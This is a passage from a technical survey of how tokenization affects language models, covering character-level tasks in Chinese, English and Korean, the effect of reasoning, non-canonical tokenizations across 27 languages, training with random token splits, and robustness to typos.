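Spelling out a word also takes more tokens and helps less where the tokenizer already breaks letters into bytes. Tekken uses 12 tokens for the four code points of the Odia word ଭାଷା. Writing out those code points before and after an edit takes at least 24 tokens, compared with about eight for a four-letter English word. Because Tekken had not merged the Odia letters into a longer token, spelling them out gives the model little except clear boundaries between them.

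### What reasoning fixes in Chinese and English

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and they often spell words out without being asked. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026 that can answer with or without it. The model's average on 15 Chinese character tasks rose from 54.4% without reasoning to 87.8% with it. The last column shows how many of 100 reasoning answers reached the 4,096-token limit.

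| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a character | 12.0 | 93 | 0 |
| Reverse the text | 6.0 | 59 | 0 |
| Name the character at a position | 23.0 | 96 | 0 |
| Give a character's position | 22.0 | 95 | 1 |
| Does the text contain a character? | 81.0 | 99 | 0 |
| Delete a character | 62.0 | 94 | 0 |
| Insert a character | 40.5 | 92 | 0 |
| Substitute a character | 53.0 | 88 | 1 |
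| Swap characters | 13.0 | 84 | 1 |
| Simplified to traditional | 77.6 | 80 | 0 |
| Traditional to simplified | 96.3 | 98 | 1 |
| Give the pronunciation | 98.0 | 99 | 0 |
| Choose the homophone | 96.5 | 99 | 1 |
| Count the strokes | 63.0 | 69 | 16 |
| Identify the radical | 71.5 | 72 | 22 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the first nine tasks, where the model acts on characters that appear in the question. The average for these tasks rises from 34.7% to 88.9%. The average for the other six, which require facts about characters such as stroke counts, rises only from 83.8% to 86.2%. Writing a character out separately doesn't supply its traditional form if the model never learned it.

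The three lowest scores among the knowledge tasks have different causes. No answer hit the limit when the model converted simplified characters to traditional ones, so the limit didn't cause those errors. On the radicals task, 22 answers hit the limit. If all of these were counted as wrong, the model was right in 72 of the 78 answers it finished, and a higher limit might have raised its score. Stroke counting falls in between, with 69 of 84 finished answers right.

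Reversal improved a lot but still failed in 41% of cases, and none of those failures came from the limit. Tokenization probably still causes some of the errors, because a byte-level version of the same model reached 93% accuracy with reasoning.

In English, reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average accuracy on CUTE from 75.2% to 89.4%. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 94% on swapping letters and from 21.2% to 85% on inserting them, but fell from 96.8% to 64% on deleting a word from a sentence. The 36 failures on that task all hit the token limit, and every answer the model finished was correct. With reasoning, the model used an average of 3,306 tokens on this task.

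Each figure comes from a single run, and the reasoning tests used 100 questions per task, so differences of a few points mean little. Zhang and colleagues did not run EXECUTE with reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 73% on character edits in Chinese and 35% in English, so the gap between languages with short and long tokens persists in a recent model.

### The price in tokens

SubTokenTest, whose probing experiment appears above, is mainly a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on individual characters. Hou and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on ten of these tasks, including masking digits in phone numbers, encoding messages and reading maps drawn with symbols. The clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base.

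| Task | V3 score | V3 tokens | R1 score | R1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask sensitive numbers | 54.0% | 241 | 96.0% | 3,216 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30.0% | 814 | 43.0% | 14,971 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77.0% | 485 | 85.0% | 3,150 |
| Read a map (FrozenLake) | 93.0% | 289 | 99.0% | 1,010 |
| Draw aligned tables | 41.0% | 425 | 23.9% | 15,281 |

R1 used between 3 and 100 times as many tokens as V3, depending on the task. Its largest gain was in rebuilding a text from a log of keystrokes, including backspaces, where V3 scored 0% and R1 scored 94%. But R1 did worse than V3 at drawing tables, despite using 36 times as many tokens.

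Limiting the reasoning removes much of the benefit. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o4-mini found diagonal lines on a Gomoku board correctly 97% of the time, using about 13,000 tokens per question. At its low setting, it used about 2,000 tokens per question and was correct 42% of the time.

More reasoning isn't always better, though, especially in small models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored 18% on the FrozenLake map, while the ordinary Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 33% using about one-ninetieth as many tokens. Hou and colleagues then controlled the length of the small reasoning model's output, cutting off its reasoning at a set length or adding "Wait" when it would have ended early. On the biological codes, its accuracy peaked at around 2,000 tokens and fell beyond that.

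These tasks use English text, codes and symbols, so they don't measure how many tokens reasoning takes in other languages. A fixed token limit should be a bigger problem for a language that needs three tokens per letter. *SyntaxBench* (2026) ranks models by accuracy per reasoning token, so a model would score lower in such a language even if it made no more mistakes.

### Reasoning in Korean

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Chinese, English and Korean suggests that reasoning helps in all three languages. R1's average score was higher than V3's by 21.0 points in English, 20.7 in Korean and 13.9 in Chinese. The averages also cover riddles and other tasks that have little to do with spelling.

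In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, models tended to do worse on ciphers in Korean than in English. Of the 12 models strong enough to compare, only Llama 4 Maverick did better in Korean, and it solved just 4.3% of the Korean ciphers. Language generally made little difference on the other puzzles, and all three frontier models did better in Korean on arithmetic puzzles where symbols stand for digits.

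A follow-up test traced the problem to splitting syllables into jamo and putting them back together. These are the first and last steps of spelling out, and they are the easy steps for English words. Models that were better at composing jamo also solved more ciphers, and this skill explained 91% of the variation in cipher solving across the 12 models. This is only a correlation, but it held after controlling for each model's general Korean ability.

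### Why models learn spelling late

Ordinary text gives a model few direct clues about spelling, because people rarely mention letters that any reader can see. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects learning in an artificial setting. They made vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random words, each a single token of four, six or eight letters, and trained small models on 19 exercises, such as removing a letter or reversing a word. They split any string outside the vocabulary into separate letters, so the models could gradually learn which letters each token contained.

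Accuracy on the letter exercises stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the words were longer, roughly in proportion to √(V × k), where V is the number of words and k the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay it by a factor of about 1.4. The table gives the training step at which the rise began, for four-letter words:

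| Model size | 8,192 words | 16,384 words | 8,192 words, letters added | 16,384 words, letters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | after 750,000 | after 750,000 | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

The delays in the two larger models, 1.44 and 1.36, fit the formula well. Larger models also learned much sooner, which helps explain why today's models can spell at all.

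The last two columns show a remedy, a small extra network with 1 million parameters that reads the letters of each token and passes the information to the main model. The main model still reads and writes ordinary tokens, so its answers stay the same length, but the extra network has to process every letter. Cosma and colleagues conclude that the extra network makes learning effectively independent of vocabulary size. Their figures only partly support this, since doubling the vocabulary more than doubled the delay in the largest model.

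The experiments also included models trained on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The ordinary model never learned the letters, while the model with the extra network did clearly better. The experiments did not compare languages. The paper's formula implies that models learn spelling sooner where tokens are short, but it assumes all words are equally common, and the languages with the shortest tokens are often the rarest in training text.

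### Random splits during training

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more clues about spelling by varying how the tokenizer's output is split during training. The method picks a token at random and, if two smaller tokens in the vocabulary spell the same text, replaces it with that pair. "Example" may stay whole in one sentence, become exam·ple in another, and break into smaller pieces in a third. By default, the method repeats this step for 10% of the number of tokens in the training text, so the token count grows by at most 10%. When the model is in use, it reads ordinary tokens and needs no extra ones.

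Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on English web text, then trained each model on word games, such as choosing which of four words contains the most n's. The model trained on randomly split tokens soon became almost perfect at the games, while the one trained on ordinary tokens did not. Random splitting also improved results on CUTE and did not lower scores on standard language tests.

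The method also works on a model that has already been trained. After 30,000 ordinary training steps, another 2,000 with random splits were enough for the 50-million-parameter model to master the games, and GPT-2 improved similarly. But these models are tiny by current standards, and all of them had to be trained on the games before the benefit appeared. Sims and colleagues tested only English.

Languages that the tokenizer handles through byte fallback would probably gain very little, because the method can't split a single byte. About 96% of the tokens MiniCPM5 uses for Khmer are single bytes, so nearly all of them would stay the same. In Chinese, the method could at most split a character's token into bytes, and those bytes don't encode its strokes.

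### Adding letters to the token vectors

A word's spelling can be spread over many tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* gives the example of the German word "hoch" (high), whose inflected forms use 19 different tokens. A model normally has to learn the letters of each one separately. Spelling bee embeddings supply them directly, by combining each token's usual vector with vectors for its bytes:

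new vector = ½ × (token vector + scaled sum of the vectors for the first 16 bytes)

Before adding the byte vectors, the method rotates each one by an amount that depends on its position in the token, so "tar" and "rat" get different sums. This adds no tokens and negligible computation. The models also learned ordinary text more efficiently, as if they had received about 8% more computation.

In a model with about 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter in an English word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but accuracy at reversing a word stayed at zero. A sum of letter vectors suits counting, whereas reversing a word requires writing its letters in a new order. Reasoning helps a model use the letter information that embeddings provide.

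The spelling tests covered only English. The model improved on exams in Chinese (from 23.0% to 25.7%) and Korean (from 13.1% to 29.8%), but these multiple-choice exams test knowledge rather than spelling, and guessing gives about 25%. The 16-byte limit would also affect scripts unequally, because it covers 16 basic Latin letters but only eight Cyrillic or five Devanagari ones. The added vector contains no new information for a token that is already a single byte.

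In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reserved part of a model's internal vector for each letter. To teach reversal, they ran the model on "abc" and "def", copied the values for "d" into the place reserved for "c", and trained the model to answer "dba" instead of "cba". This adds no tokens, but someone has to specify the correct procedure for every task. On English data, the method corrected spelling in context better than models that read characters, but those models were better at reversal.

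### Practice and programs

The best evidence outside English comes from training models on character exercises. In *Bolmo*, training on English exercises raised scores across the languages of EXECUTE. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that fine-tuning raised scores on multilingual strings from 55.3% to 82.5% for Gemma 2 9B, from 39.4% to 79.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.5% to 83.2% for Mistral 7B. Scores for general abilities changed by about one point on average. The multilingual score is a single figure, so it doesn't show which languages gained most.

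In those tests, the models wrote short programs to make the edits, so the scores reflect coding skill as well as knowledge of letters. Using a program adds few tokens for languages whose words are split into many pieces, because only the word itself takes more tokens and the model never has to spell it out. But the result depends on how the program divides text into characters. Python treats each code point as a character, so its usual one-line reversal breaks Hindi words such as नमस्ते.

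## The same text cut in a different way

It is hard to isolate the tokenizer's effect by comparing languages, because they also differ in script, word length and training text. Researchers can isolate it by keeping the text and the model fixed and changing only the token boundaries. A model accepts any sequence of token numbers, so a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and feed in "rest" as four single-letter tokens (r·e·s·t) instead of one.

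Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue that splitting the same text into different tokens is a cleaner test than using typos or paraphrases, which change the string itself. A misspelled question may be harder to understand because information is missing, but a retokenized question still contains every letter. However, smaller tokens make the input longer, so a drop in accuracy could come from the extra length.

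### All the ways to cut one word

The valid tokenizations of a string are all the sequences of vocabulary entries that spell exactly that string. The canonical tokenization is the one the tokenizer produces, and all others are non-canonical. The toy vocabulary built earlier, which has single letters plus the tokens st, est and rest, allows four tokenizations of "rest":

| Valid tokenization | Tokens | Type |
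|---|---|---|
| rest | 1 | canonical |
| r·est | 2 | non-canonical |
| r·e·st | 3 | non-canonical |
| r·e·s·t | 4 | non-canonical, character-level |

A four-letter word can be cut in three places, which gives 2³ = 8 possible segmentations. Four of them need re, res or es, which this vocabulary lacks, so only the other four are valid. With real vocabularies, the number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

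Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call a model tokenization-invariant when f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two valid tokenizations t₁ and t₂ of the same string, where f(t) is the model's output for a token sequence t. They measure departures from invariance by how much a benchmark score falls when a non-canonical tokenization replaces the canonical one.

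To make every tokenization of a word equally likely, the sampling method weights each choice of token by the number of ways to finish the word after it. For "rest", the first token can be "rest", which finishes the word, or "r", which leaves three ways to continue. Choosing between these two with equal probability would produce the whole word half the time. The method instead picks "r" three times out of four, so each of the four tokenizations is equally likely.

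### English under random and character-level cuts

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (trained to answer requests) on 20 English benchmarks. The table shows what share of its ordinary score each model kept on average.

| Model | Random cuts | Character-level cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
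| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is remarkable for a model trained on canonical tokenizations, but it is the best of the three. The averages also slightly overstate the models' performance, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can earn part of the score by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into characters. Guessing would score about 25%, so OLMo 2 kept 43% of its score but only 19% of its advantage over guessing.

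Finer cuts generally lowered accuracy more, but some tasks improved when the new boundaries suited them. Character-level cuts raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting a letter from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100·000·0. Grouping them from the right, as 1·000·000, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

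Access to individual letters didn't always help, even on a spelling test. When Zheng and colleagues split the text into characters, Llama 3.1's score on CUTE fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. The split may have hurt the model's performance on CUTE's word-level tasks, as happened with Edman and colleagues' byte version of English.

### How models put the pieces back together

The robustness depends heavily on instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave requests cut into single characters to base models, which are trained only to continue text, the replies were full of words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 90.8% of words cut into letters, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word cut into letters from a real misspelling.

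Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the text but treat it as badly spelled. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model answers in its own style. This may also explain why Llama 3.3 gave garbled answers to English bytes in EXECUTE, where the solved examples in the prompt may have led it to continue a pattern.

Some of the ability to handle recut text develops earlier, during pretraining. Jain and colleagues measured how much recutting a programming problem changed OLMo 2 7B's internal vectors at different points in training. During pretraining, the average change shrank in every layer they show except the last. Success on recut problems rose gradually over the same period, then jumped with instruction tuning, as did success on normally cut ones.

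Models largely turn the letters back into words internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters and checked whether the internal vectors came to resemble the embeddings of the original tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, over 95% of the original tokens were recovered in this way. When they removed the recovered tokens from the early layers, accuracy dropped, so the model was using them. Blocking attention between letters of the same token in early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy.

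Long tokens were generally harder to recover. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 86% of two-character tokens but 39% of those with five or more characters. But the recovery rate doesn't explain why some model families lose less accuracy than others. On ARC-Easy, Qwen 2.5 7B recovered 53.8% of the tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points.

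The position of the cut also affects a model's predictions. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single-token English words in two and compared the results with the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, ad·vanced led to nearly the same predictions as "advanced", including the continuation "technology". Advance·d led to predictions such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. Much of the joining happens in the model's second layer, where attention brings information from the first piece to the last and the next part of the layer combines the two.

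Both studies of the mechanism cover only English. If a model handles unfamiliar tokenizations by rebuilding familiar tokens, it should do worse in languages where it has learned fewer of them, but neither study tests this.

### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the behavioural test in 27 languages, from English, German and Chinese to Basque, Swahili and Thai, using three instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks. They recut the whole prompt, including the answer options, but not the system prompt. For random cuts, they averaged five draws. The table shows what percentage of its canonical score each model lost, averaged over languages.

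| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama, characters | Qwen3 8B, random | Qwen3, characters | Gemma 3 12B, random | Gemma 3, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic problems) | 27.5 | 48.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| MLQA (finding answers in a passage) | 24.4 | 41.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (exam questions) | 20.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
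| Multi-ARC (school science) | 24.3 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Multi-HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 25.8 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 27.3 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 20.2 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| Average | 23.8 | 41.0 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its losses in English were 12.3% with random cuts and 20.6% with character-level cuts, about half its losses across the 27 languages. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, and because Zheng and colleagues only split existing tokens further, while Ghosh and Jyothi also allowed new tokens to cross the old boundaries.

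General ability explains little of the difference between models. Llama and Qwen3 had almost the same average canonical score (63.9 and 64.7), yet Llama lost more than twice as much. Gemma had the highest canonical score, 74.4, but lost more than Qwen3 with character-level cuts. Size did help within the Qwen3 family, where the loss on MLQA with random cuts fell from 14.6% with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% with 14 billion.

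#### Which languages suffer most

Ghosh and Jyothi split Multi-ARC text into progressively smaller tokens. Performance in English stayed comparatively stable in all three models. Qwen3 was also comparatively stable in French, Portuguese and Russian, but its performance fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma got much worse in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque when the tokens were smallest. Llama's performance also fell a lot in German, French and Portuguese.

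They suggest that performance is more fragile in languages with less training text. That fits Basque, where Qwen3's canonical score was only 45.6%, but it doesn't fit Dutch well, where Qwen3 scored 79.9%, close to its 80.9% in French. A model can evidently perform fairly well in a language and still depend on the usual tokenization.

The languages ranked differently for robustness in a test of translation matching, so no single ranking holds for every task. For each sentence, Ghosh and Jyothi took the model's final internal vector and compared it with those of sentences in another language to find the closest match. European languages with plenty of training text had the highest accuracy but lost the most when the cuts changed. Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less, and Thai was the most sensitive.

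### Longer input or unfamiliar boundaries

To control for length, Ghosh and Jyothi reran Multi-ARC using only non-canonical tokenizations of nearly the same length as the canonical one. The table shows some of Qwen3's scores for tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one.

| Language | Canonical | Recut, similar length | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 | +0.4 |
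| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| Dutch | 79.9 | 76.8 | −3.1 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | −4.4 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 | −4.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | −5.3 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | −7.8 |

At equal length, the average drop over all 24 languages in this test was 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for unrestricted random cuts. So moving the boundaries does harm even when the input doesn't get longer, but more than half of the original drop disappears. Ghosh and Jyothi write that the gap "largely persists" at equal length, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support.

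Length may not have caused the rest. A tokenization of nearly the same length may keep most of the original tokens, so the control probably reduces both the number of extra tokens and the number of changed ones. A better control would vary the length while holding the number of changed tokens constant.

### The link with fragmentation, and nine missing languages

Ghosh and Jyothi also claim that languages with more tokens per word are significantly more sensitive to recutting, but the statistical analysis they report only compares questions within a single language. They predicted whether a model would answer a recut Multi-ARC question correctly from whether it answered the canonical version correctly and how many tokens per word that version had. A negative coefficient for tokens per word means that questions originally split into more tokens per word were more likely to be answered incorrectly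 after recutting.

The coefficients were −1.11 for English, −0.97 for Chinese, −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. One extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.33 in English and 0.87 in Basque. Ghosh and Jyothi give a significance level only for English (p = 0.021). These regressions compare questions within each language, so they can't show that a heavily fragmented language is more sensitive than a lightly fragmented one. The effect is largest in English and smallest in Basque, although Basque lost far more at matched length.

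The languages that could test the claim best are missing from the main comparison. Ghosh and Jyothi left out Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu because Qwen3's tokenizer already cuts them almost into characters, which leaves little room for alternatives. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen3's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences have only one with Qwen3's, so there is nothing to compare. (Nepali seems to have stayed in the Multi-ARC average anyway, since the published figure for Qwen3 comes out right only with Nepali included.)

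Separate Multi-ARC results cover all of the nine except Armenian and Marathi. Averaged over these seven languages, the scores are:

| Model | Canonical | Random cuts | Character-level cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 40.9 |

With character-level cuts, Qwen3 lost about 9% of its score in these languages, compared with 16.0% in the main set. By this measure, it was less sensitive in the languages its tokenizer fragments most, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Gemma, whose tokenizer allows many more ways to cut the same text, lost about 24%.

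Leaving these languages out made the comparison between models fairer, but it also hid a limit to the claim that sensitivity rises with fragmentation. If a tokenizer already gives every character its own token, cutting the text into characters changes nothing and the loss is zero, so sensitivity can't keep rising all the way to that point. The test hardly changes the input in Gujarati, so a small loss there isn't evidence of invariance. Qwen3 still lost about 4 points on average in the seven languages, which is a lot for such a small change, and its score in Tamil (36.1%) was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

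The results make more sense if unfamiliar token boundaries cause much of the damage. Character-level German is unfamiliar to a model trained on whole German words, whereas Qwen3's tokenizer always splits Gujarati nearly into single characters. This test therefore can't show how much fine splitting worsens a model's handling of a language in ordinary use. Measuring that would require training the same model with different tokenizers.

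### Training on varied cuts

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on many segmentations should help. Ghosh and Jyothi tried this with Qwen3 8B and 1,116 English training questions from Multi-ARC. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the most varied version, each question appeared 30 times, with segmentations ranging from canonical to character-level. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on 30 identical canonical versions of each question. The table gives average accuracy across the test languages.

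| Training | Canonical | Random | Characters | Loss, random | Loss, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| 30 copies, varied cuts | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6% | 15.5% |

Varied cuts gave the best accuracy in all three conditions, and the gains carried over from English to the other languages. But identical copies produced most of the improvement, giving 2.9 of the 3.5 points gained on canonical text and 1.9 of the 3.2 on character-level text. Varying the cuts added about one point on recut text.

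The relative loss hardly changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6% with random cuts and from 16.0% to 15.5% with character-level cuts. The model mainly got better at the benchmark, though Ghosh and Jyothi call the method an effective mitigation. Varied cuts did at least avoid the slight increase in relative loss that came with training on identical copies.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much stronger result in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the English word games of Sims and colleagues. After training on canonical tokens, the model scored 94.0%, but random cuts lowered its score by 29.8 points. After training with StochasTok's random splits, it scored 94.8%, and random cuts lowered its score by only 0.5 points.

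They also improved the method by sampling evenly from all valid tokenizations with a given number of splits. This includes tokenizations that repeatedly splitting tokens in two can miss, such as re·vol·ution when neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Even sampling helped most when Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging tokenization of each question. Accuracy then fell to 6.1% for the model trained on canonical tokens, but only to 69.6% for one trained with even sampling.

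Several differences could explain why the repair worked much better here. Steger and colleagues used 10,000 training questions with ten random cuts each and a learning rate 40 times higher, so their training could change the model far more. Their test questions were also all in English and of the same few types as the training questions. Multi-ARC tests knowledge in many languages, and training on English cuts gives the model no practice at rebuilding Hungarian or Hindi words. Nobody has yet combined the stronger training with varied cuts in several languages.

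Showing the model a few examples takes less compute but helps less. Steger and colleagues put ten solved word games, cut into tokens in varied ways, into the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Recutting a question then lowered the model's score by 5.7 points, down from 11.5 without the examples. The benefit on general benchmarks was mostly small.

Varying the cuts from the start of training makes a model worse at handling text cut in the canonical way. Steger and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters on heavily split text, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 37.8% to 33.0% with canonical cuts but rose from 27.2% to 31.2% with random ones. Part of the decline occurs because the model also learns to produce unusual tokens. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying the cuts in the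 question while keeping the answer canonical.

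## Typos, missing accents and other altered letters

A typo changes a letter, which moving the token boundaries alone does not. It usually also moves the boundaries around that letter, so the model has to process both a wrong letter and unfamiliar tokens. How far the boundaries move depends on the tokenizer.

### How one wrong letter re-cuts a word

The table applies the earlier toy vocabulary, in which "rest" is a single token, to two typos made on an English keyboard, where r is between e and t.

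| Typed | After s + t | After e + st | After r + est | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest | r·e·st | r·est | rest | 1 |
| eest | e·e·st | e·est | e·est | 2 |
| resr | r·e·s·r | r·e·s·r | r·e·s·r | 4 |

Each merge builds on the one before it. The typo in "eest" blocks only the last merge, so "est" remains a single token. In "resr", the missing t blocks the first merge and therefore all the others, leaving the word as separate letters.

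Altıntaş and colleagues give a real example from Turkish. In "gün sayısı" (number of days), typing the space one letter too late produces "güns ayısı". The token edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old token sequence into the new one, divided by the length of the old sequence. The table gives this distance for four of the tokenizers they list, ignoring spaces at the start of tokens.

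| Tokenizer | gün sayısı | güns ayısı | Edits | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | gün·sayısı | gü·ns·ay·ısı | 4 | 2.00 |
| mBERT | gün·sayısı | gün·s·ay·ısı | 3 | 1.50 |
| GPT-2 | 7 tokens, including n·say | 7 tokens, with ns·ay instead | 2 | 0.29 |
| ByT5 | 13 bytes | 13 bytes | 2 | 0.15 |

mBERT is a multilingual Google model from 2018, and ByT5 is a Google model that treats every byte as a token. Llama 3.2 and mBERT have a token for the whole word "sayısı" and lose it. GPT-2 has few Turkish tokens to lose, so its sequence hardly changes. The fragments can also mislead a model, since "ay" happens to be the Turkish word for month.

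### Wrong letters and missing words in English

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much noise changes the tokens of English text, using five tokenizers. Replacing 10% of the characters at random gave a token edit distance of 0.66 to 0.86, while deleting 10% of the words gave 0.09 to 0.11. Character noise therefore changed the tokens about 6 to 10 times as much. At higher noise rates, the ratio fell towards 4.

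Part of that ratio comes from the number of words affected rather than from re-cutting. When one character in ten is wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas only 10% of words go missing in the other condition. Tao and colleagues also report that one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7, so a wrong letter disrupts the token sequence perhaps two or three times as much. But at the same token edit distance, changing words shifted a sentence's internal vector about three times as far as changing characters, so the greater disruption to the tokens doesn't make a wrong letter worse for the model.

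Models also differ more in how they respond to wrong characters than to missing words. Tao and colleagues traced how each model's performance fell as noise increased, then measured the spread between the resulting curves as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Across nine models that turn sentences into vectors for search and comparison, the spread was 2.2% for missing words and 14.2% for wrong characters. Across 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the figures were 2.0% and 4.8%.

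They attribute the spread to tokenizers splitting the same misspelling differently. To test this, they kept the share of wrong characters fixed but grouped the errors into longer runs. Going from single characters to runs of twelve lowered the token edit distance from 0.73 to 0.36 and the spread between the sentence models from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits their explanation, but longer runs also damage fewer words, so the token splits weren't the only thing that changed.

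Some of the variation between language models must have causes other than the tokenizer. Seven of the 18 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and presumably share a tokenizer. With 10% of characters wrong, their next-token predictions shifted by 0.266 to 0.363 on Tao and colleagues' measure, which covers most of the range for all 18 models (0.241 to 0.363). The three largest Qwen2.5 models shifted more than any other model.

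### The same model with fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, which consists of 14 models and a test, to compare languages. The models have the same design, about one billion parameters, the same mix of training text and matching starting values, but each uses a different existing tokenizer. The training mix was 40% English and 15% each of Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

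The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of Japan or the number of days in a week. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them in ways that people alter text in practice. With smaller sets on arithmetic and science, this gives about 5,000 items. The measure is the share of accuracy a model loses:

loss = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on clean text

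A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a loss of 0.25. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Type of change | English | Other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (typos, scanning errors, misplaced spaces) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Word forms (contractions, compounds, suffixes) | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Foreign keyboards and romanization | – | 0.31 |
| Added accents and vowel marks | – | 0.44 |
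| Mathematical notation (LaTeX) | 0.22 | – |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 0.28 | – |
| Decorative Unicode letters | 0.53 | – |

The two columns differ in the kind of change tested as well as in language. Most of the English loss for word forms comes from contractions, such as "Google's" for "Google is", which led to a loss of 0.28. The Turkish items changed suffixes instead, which led to losses of 0.04 to 0.07. So these figures don't show that models handle Turkish word structure better than English.

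The non-English average for spelling and grammar mistakes combines very different results for Turkish and Italian. Spelling mistakes lowered performance by 0.22 in Turkish, 0.14 in English and 0.09 in Italian. Grammar mistakes lowered it by 0.13 in Turkish and 0.04 in English, and had no effect in Italian. English had smaller losses than Turkish on both, but the low Italian losses bring the non-English average below the English one.

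A Turkish mistake doesn't always produce worse tokens. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits the correct "saatteki" (in the hour) into sa·atte·ki, but it splits the incorrect "saatdeki" into saat·de·ki, the word for hour followed by two suffixes. Even so, the model with this tokenizer lost more to Turkish grammar mistakes (0.29) than any of the other models.

For noise, removing spaces cost 0.17 in English but 0.53 in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces to remove, so the Chinese items are in Pinyin, the official spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and the change of script probably causes much of the loss. Hitting a neighbouring key is a fairer comparison, because all five languages have items of this kind. (For Chinese, these items replace a character with one that sounds similar or is close to it on the keyboard.)

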